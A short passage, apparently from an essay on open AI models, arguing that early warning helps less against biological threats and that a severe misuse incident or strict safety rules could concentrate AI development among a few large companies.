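The reply is weaker for biology. A software company can release a fix in weeks, but a country could need years to install air filters in its buildings or stockpile vaccines, so a head start of a few months would make little difference.

A severe incident could also undo what open models had achieved. If terrorists used one to kill thousands of people, voters might demand that governments allow only a few trusted companies to build advanced AI, or take over the work themselves. Even rules that applied equally to all companies could have a similar effect, because large companies can more easily afford to comply. Azoulay and colleagues cite research showing that the market for web services became more concentrated after the European Union introduced its privacy law, the GDPR. They warn that strict AI safety rules could likewise strengthen the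 leading companies.
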